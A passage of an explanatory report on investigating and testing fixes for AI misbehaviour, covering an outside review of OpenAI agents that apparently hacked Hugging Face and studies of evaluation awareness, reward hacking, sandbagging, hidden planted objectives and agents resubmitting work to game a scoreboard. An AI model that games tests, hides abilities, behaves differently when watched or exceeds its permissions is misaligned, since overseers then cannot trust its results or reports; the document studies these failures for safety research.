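| What METR wanted investigators to be able to do | What happened in this case |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
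| Read complete records | They read about 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interview staff | They spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
| Trace the behavior to its origins in training | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned remedies would work | Out of scope |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues give June 26 as the formal starting date, but say that virtually all their data came from July 7 or later. They investigated the agents and the test the agents were taking, and had no mandate to ask what the team did with its discovery in May or why staff let the evaluation continue in June. The investigation therefore tested OpenAI's account of its agents but not its account of how its staff acted, which is where the learning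 cycle broke down.

OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. On the online forum LessWrong, where a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* was posted, a commenter criticized the company for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The investigators were more positive. They took no payment, said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, since the redactions seem to have done little harm this time, but a company that can choose the questions and redact the findings might restrict investigators more when it expects worse results.

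The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. Barkett and colleagues recommend the same model because the board is independent of the industry and its regulator, and publishes its findings in full. They also suggest an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like aviation's. Such a system might have given the team that saw the message board in May another way to raise the alarm, and it would keep a record of warnings even when no accident follows.

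Even an independent investigation can be distorted by hindsight if it begins after an accident, which is one reason for regular reviews. METR argues in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising than reviews of single models at release. The Hugging Face attack supports this view, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that was mainly responsible, so a review at release would never have taken place.

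## Experiments that test explanations of model behavior

Unlike an airline or a bank, an AI developer can often repeat an event with one thing changed, because its model is a computer file that can be copied. Engineers can give copies of the model inputs that differ in one detail and compare the answers. They can also go back to an earlier copy and train it again without the step they suspect. Developers therefore have a better chance of finding out why something happened, if they can afford the experiments and the model behaves in tests as it does with customers.

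### Rerunning and retraining a model

One program was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin. Anyone who had watched it collect a hundred coins would have wrongly concluded that it was looking for them, and could have discovered the mistake by moving the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and propose a related test for language models, in which researchers give a model contrasting beliefs and see how its behavior changes. For example, researchers might teach one copy of a model that graders like short answers and another that they like long ones. If the two copies then wrote answers of different lengths, their beliefs about what graders like would be part of the explanation.

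The easiest test is to rerun a model with one line added to its instructions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) did this with a model that had a planted habit of producing a certain marker. The marker became more common when the added line described the situation as an evaluation, and almost disappeared when the line said it was not one. Since nothing else in the input changed, the line must account for the difference. A line saying the model was in real use had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also evaluate a model that is in use. Even a one-line experiment can therefore change something other than what the experimenter intended.

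Retraining can test explanations of where a behavior came from, but the number of possible versions grows quickly with the number of changes. A company that made five changes to a model would have to train 32 versions to try every combination. It could train only six, one with all the changes and five that each leave one out. This would reveal two changes that cause a fault only in combination, because removing either would eliminate the fault. It would miss the cause if either of two changes were enough to produce the fault, because the fault would persist when only one was removed. Testing each change alone would miss faults that require a combination, so it could have missed the cause of GPT-4o's flattery.

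Chance also affects training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of a model, changing only the random numbers used in training. The training data included a few examples of an assistant answering as Adolf Hitler would. When the researchers later told the copies to be funny while roleplaying, some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90 percent of answers. A developer who tested a suspected cause by training one copy with it and one without could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of that cause.

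Companies can afford to train several copies of every version of a small model, but doing the same for the largest models is much less affordable. They therefore have good reason to test an explanation on a small model first, although the result may not hold for the large one.

### Less misconduct or better test-taking

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported on training models against covert misconduct, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. The models misbehaved less in tests afterwards. The training may have improved their conduct, but a model can also get a better result by becoming better at recognizing tests.

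Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the tasks it recognizes as tests and in 10 percent of all other tasks. It recognizes 20 percent of tests before training and 80 percent afterwards.

| | Tests the model recognizes | Misconduct measured in tests | Misconduct in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2% | 10% |
| After training | 80% | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% | 10% |

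Measured misconduct falls by about two-thirds, while customers see no improvement. The developer would have a control group, accurate counts and a false lesson.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or apparent recognition, that it is being tested. OpenAI found that its o3 model and later ones reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen as training to improve their abilities continued. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of tests of models' conduct. Some of the fall in misconduct reported in 2025 therefore likely came from evaluation awareness, though this evidence doesn't show how much. Anyone who attributes the whole fall to better conduct is probably learning a false lesson.

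Counting how often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable way to measure how often it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal activity anyone can inspect. For each model, they found a simple formula that used this activity to tell test questions from real users' messages. Given one of each, the best formula picked out the test question more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet an AI judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers, and the formula barely predicted which answers would show it. Test questions also differ from real messages in subject and style, so the formula may partly have detected those differences. But a developer who finds no mention of a test in a model's reasoning still has little evidence that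 the model did not recognize it.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures how often a model mentions being tested and how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. It also runs tasks taken from real use inside a test environment, which helps show whether the model recognizes a test by the task or by the surroundings. A company can go further and run a new model on live users' messages without showing users its answers, as Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From More to Better*.

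Other researchers have changed a model's awareness of being tested and measured the effect on its behavior. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found two kinds of this awareness in the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B. The model sometimes treated a request as a test of whether it could follow instructions, and sometimes as a test of its limits. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. To check whether the reasoning caused the difference, they took cases with no mention of a test and inserted such a thought at the start of the reasoning. Ten of the 11 inserted thoughts moved compliance in the predicted direction. A developer who reports only that awareness fell by half could therefore have removed the harmless kind and left the kind that matters for safety.

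*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence on the other side. The researchers made two models less aware that they were being tested, which should have increased their measured bias towards their own survival if they had been hiding it. The bias did not increase in either model. However, one of them had originally mentioned being tested in only 0.8 percent of answers, so there may have been little awareness to remove. When the researchers made that model more aware, its measured bias fell from 56.7 to 39.9 percent. Awareness can evidently make this model appear less biased, even if it had not distorted the original result.

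A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test may be giving researchers what they seem to want rather than hiding something. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that strengthening the internal features linked to flattery raised one model's evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening those linked to scheming. A developer who mistakes flattery for scheming will train against the wrong fault.

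Evaluators can also decide that a test result supports no lesson. Heidari and colleagues describe a case from a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment, meaning how far its conduct matches what its developers intend. The model had said so often that it was being tested that the evaluator could not trust the results. The decision left the developer without an answer, but a reassuring score based on those results would have been worse.

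### Fixes that pass the usual tests

A fix can also look better than it is when the tests resemble the training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, and this had led to wider misconduct. They then gave the models ordinary safety training, using chat-like prompts and human feedback. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misconduct fell to zero in chat tests, but in some tests of agentic tasks it remained at up to 70 percent of its earlier rate.

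A company that ran only chat tests would have concluded that the training completely fixed the problem, and might have made that training standard. Anthropic's researchers avoided this false lesson because they also tested the model on agentic tasks, where they had reason to suspect the problem remained. It is harder to know which tasks to suspect when nobody knows what was wrong with the training data.

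Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same pattern in smaller experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior begins to behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. The researchers applied several proposed fixes and tested each model with both ordinary questions and questions that resembled the bad training data.

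| Proposed fix | Bad answers to ordinary questions | Bad answers when the question resembled the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mix poisonous fish recipes (20% of the data) with harmless recipes | 0% | 8.7% for a question about being bored on a fishing trip |
| Mix insecure code (20%) with good chat answers | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Train on insecure code, then on 10,000 good chat answers | Near zero | 0.41% |
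| Have users in the training data ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The last row corrects an earlier lesson. The original research on emergent misalignment found no general misconduct in models trained on the teaching version, and suggested this was because the request gave an innocent reason for the bad code. The later study, by some of the same researchers, found misconduct when the test questions also mentioned a class. Control models trained on secure code showed almost none with either kind of question, so the wording of the questions alone could not explain it. Misconduct was much rarer in the older GPT-4o (0.3 percent) than in GPT-4.1 (7.1 percent), so the correction also has limits.

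The third row is also weaker evidence than it looks. Three models each answered eight questions 100 times, so 0.41 percent is roughly ten bad answers in 2,400. The extra training had reduced misconduct both in the coding context and in ordinary conversation. A developer could rightly conclude that it helped, but not that it had removed the fault.

These experiments do not require a model that intends to deceive. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model whose behavior depends on features of a test from one that uses those features to pursue different aims in different settings. The model in the fish recipe example seems to be the first kind, since nothing suggests it was avoiding detection. A finite set of tests can miss either kind, because developers can only check the situations they think of.

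Anthropic's study also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the bad behavior is acceptable, to keep it from learning to behave badly elsewhere. This reduced general misconduct by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues found that it also prevented most misconduct in ordinary tests of their own models, but that the training instruction could bring the misconduct back. In the Hitler experiment, models trained without inoculation prompting claimed to be Hitler in 31 percent of answers to a question about their name. Models trained with it almost never did when the researchers added no instruction, but repeating the training instruction raised the figure to nearly 100 percent. Some instructions that resembled the training instruction, or said the opposite, also brought the claim back.

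The two studies differed in several ways. Anthropic's models learned from their own answers, wrote out their reasoning and had picked up a fault that may be less harmful. Dubiński and colleagues tested the first two differences separately. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, the rate of misconduct under the training instruction fell from 21.6 to 11.6 percent. In a different model, that rate fell from 6.3 to 3.1 percent when the training data included reasoning. Both differences probably help explain why the remedy worked better at Anthropic. But the experiments were small and did not include the reinforcement learning that Anthropic used, in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards.

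### Searching for a planted objective

An explanation of a model's behavior is easier to check if somebody already knows the answer. In March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective connected with reward hacking and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), but with only four teams the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 99 percent. The teams also couldn't try again, because they now knew the answer.

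Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent solved it 13 percent of the time. Agents tended to fix on an early hypothesis, and pooling many agents' findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Success depended largely on tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data. However, the researchers had also used this puzzle while developing the agents. They took steps to avoid tailoring the agents to it, but acknowledged that the results might not be representative.

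Sheshadri and colleagues checked the lesson about tools more widely by building 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess. An agent using ordinary chat found the behavior 35.5 percent of the time, counting a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. The most useful tool, which tried many openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent.

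Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity helped much less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models trained more strongly against confessing. The advice to rely on such tools was therefore too broad, though not necessarily wrong for the first puzzle. The later experiments used a different agent and did not let it search the training data, so they do not test the advice about searching.

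One tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered model often admitted to faults it did not have. The agents followed these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3 percent. A company that treated such confessions as proof might train its model to remove a fault it never had, find no sign of the fault afterward, and wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

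In the exercises at Anthropic, every model had something for the auditors to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding abilities during tests. The opposing team had given some of the models that were not sandbagging odd habits, such as switching languages. The auditors misclassified most of the models and at first judged every model that was not sandbagging to be doing so. Some methods looked more promising after the auditors knew the answers, but Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that those methods would have worked in the blinded game.

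Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test reliably restored its full performance on that test. But models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer could still reasonably give every model this training before measuring its abilities.

### Repairs on a scoreboard

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, let AI agents look for fixes as well as faults. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten problems, including deception and flattery, in smaller models. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score. Agents had up to 48 hours to work on each problem.

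The score began with the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each test:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised honesty from 40 to 70 percent on one test would close half the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 33 percent but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents gained nothing by fixing flattery on one test while leaving it unchanged on another.

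Trying many methods can still produce a winner by luck. Chen and colleagues note that the best result was chosen from about 150 scored methods, so its score tends to be too high. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be, on average, about 5 points above the true value. Some agents exploited this randomness by resubmitting the same work in the hope of a better score. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved such resubmissions. One resubmission reached the top three on its scoreboard.

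The main results also rested on a test that the researchers hid from the agents for each problem. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this test in all ten cases. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in a thousand tries. The researchers also used the hidden test to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer serve as a clean final test of the ones they chose. For that, they used a separate audit in which an AI system held longer conversations with each model. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length.

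The fixes passed unseen tests. The experiment also suggests why such tests matter, since improvement did not carry over to other tests when the agents could improve only one. In another trial, the researchers required more original methods. These did at least as well on the scored tests, but in the final audit the new method was much better at reducing power-seeking and worse at reducing flattery, a loss that the scored tests did not show.

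The experiment's most striking result is less secure. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 percent in an audit of all ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise scores on the same kind of audit. The researchers rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested, which removed one misleading way to raise the score, but choosing the best of more than 50 attempts still favored a high result. A company would draw the wrong lesson if it concluded that a few thousand examples can nearly replace its usual safety training. Chen and colleagues do not claim this, and they note that they measured only ten problems.

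### What a fair test of a fix needs

Suppose the chatbot company wants to know whether its new reward weights reduce flattery, and whether they do so for the reason its engineer gives. Before training, the engineer should write down what she expects, such as a fall in flattering replies from 40 percent to below 20 percent with no loss of helpfulness, and what would count against her explanation. If the weights are responsible, a setting halfway between the old and new ones should reduce flattery by an intermediate amount, and the new weights should also reduce it when used with the old grading instructions.

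Chen and colleagues used part of this safeguard. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it, and the system froze the paper before any result arrived, so the agent could not later invent a different reason for its success. But the paper did not have to include a forecast, so an agent could still give a reason that would fit any score.

The company also needs a comparison model that gets the same amount of training on the same messages, but with the old weights. The untrained model would be a poor comparison because any further training might change how the chatbot talks, just as training improved some of the innocent models in the sandbagging game. The company should train several copies with the new weights and several with the old, using different random seeds, and compare the two groups. If flattery falls equally in both, the new weights did not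 cause the drop.

Finally, the company needs tests it did not use to develop the fix. It could divide its messages into three sets. The engineer would use the first to adjust the weights and the second to choose among the best versions, while someone outside her team kept the third for the final comparison. The third set should include some messages from real use and kinds of conversation missing from the first two sets, such as long coding tasks. Half of the third set could include a line stating that the conversation is a test, and the other half a line stating that it is not. If the new model flatters less only in the conversations labeled as tests, the engineer has taught it to recognize tests.

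These precautions cannot rule out a fault in a situation that nobody thought to include. The company also needs a new third set if it dislikes the final result, adjusts the weights and runs that set again, because the set has then become part of development.
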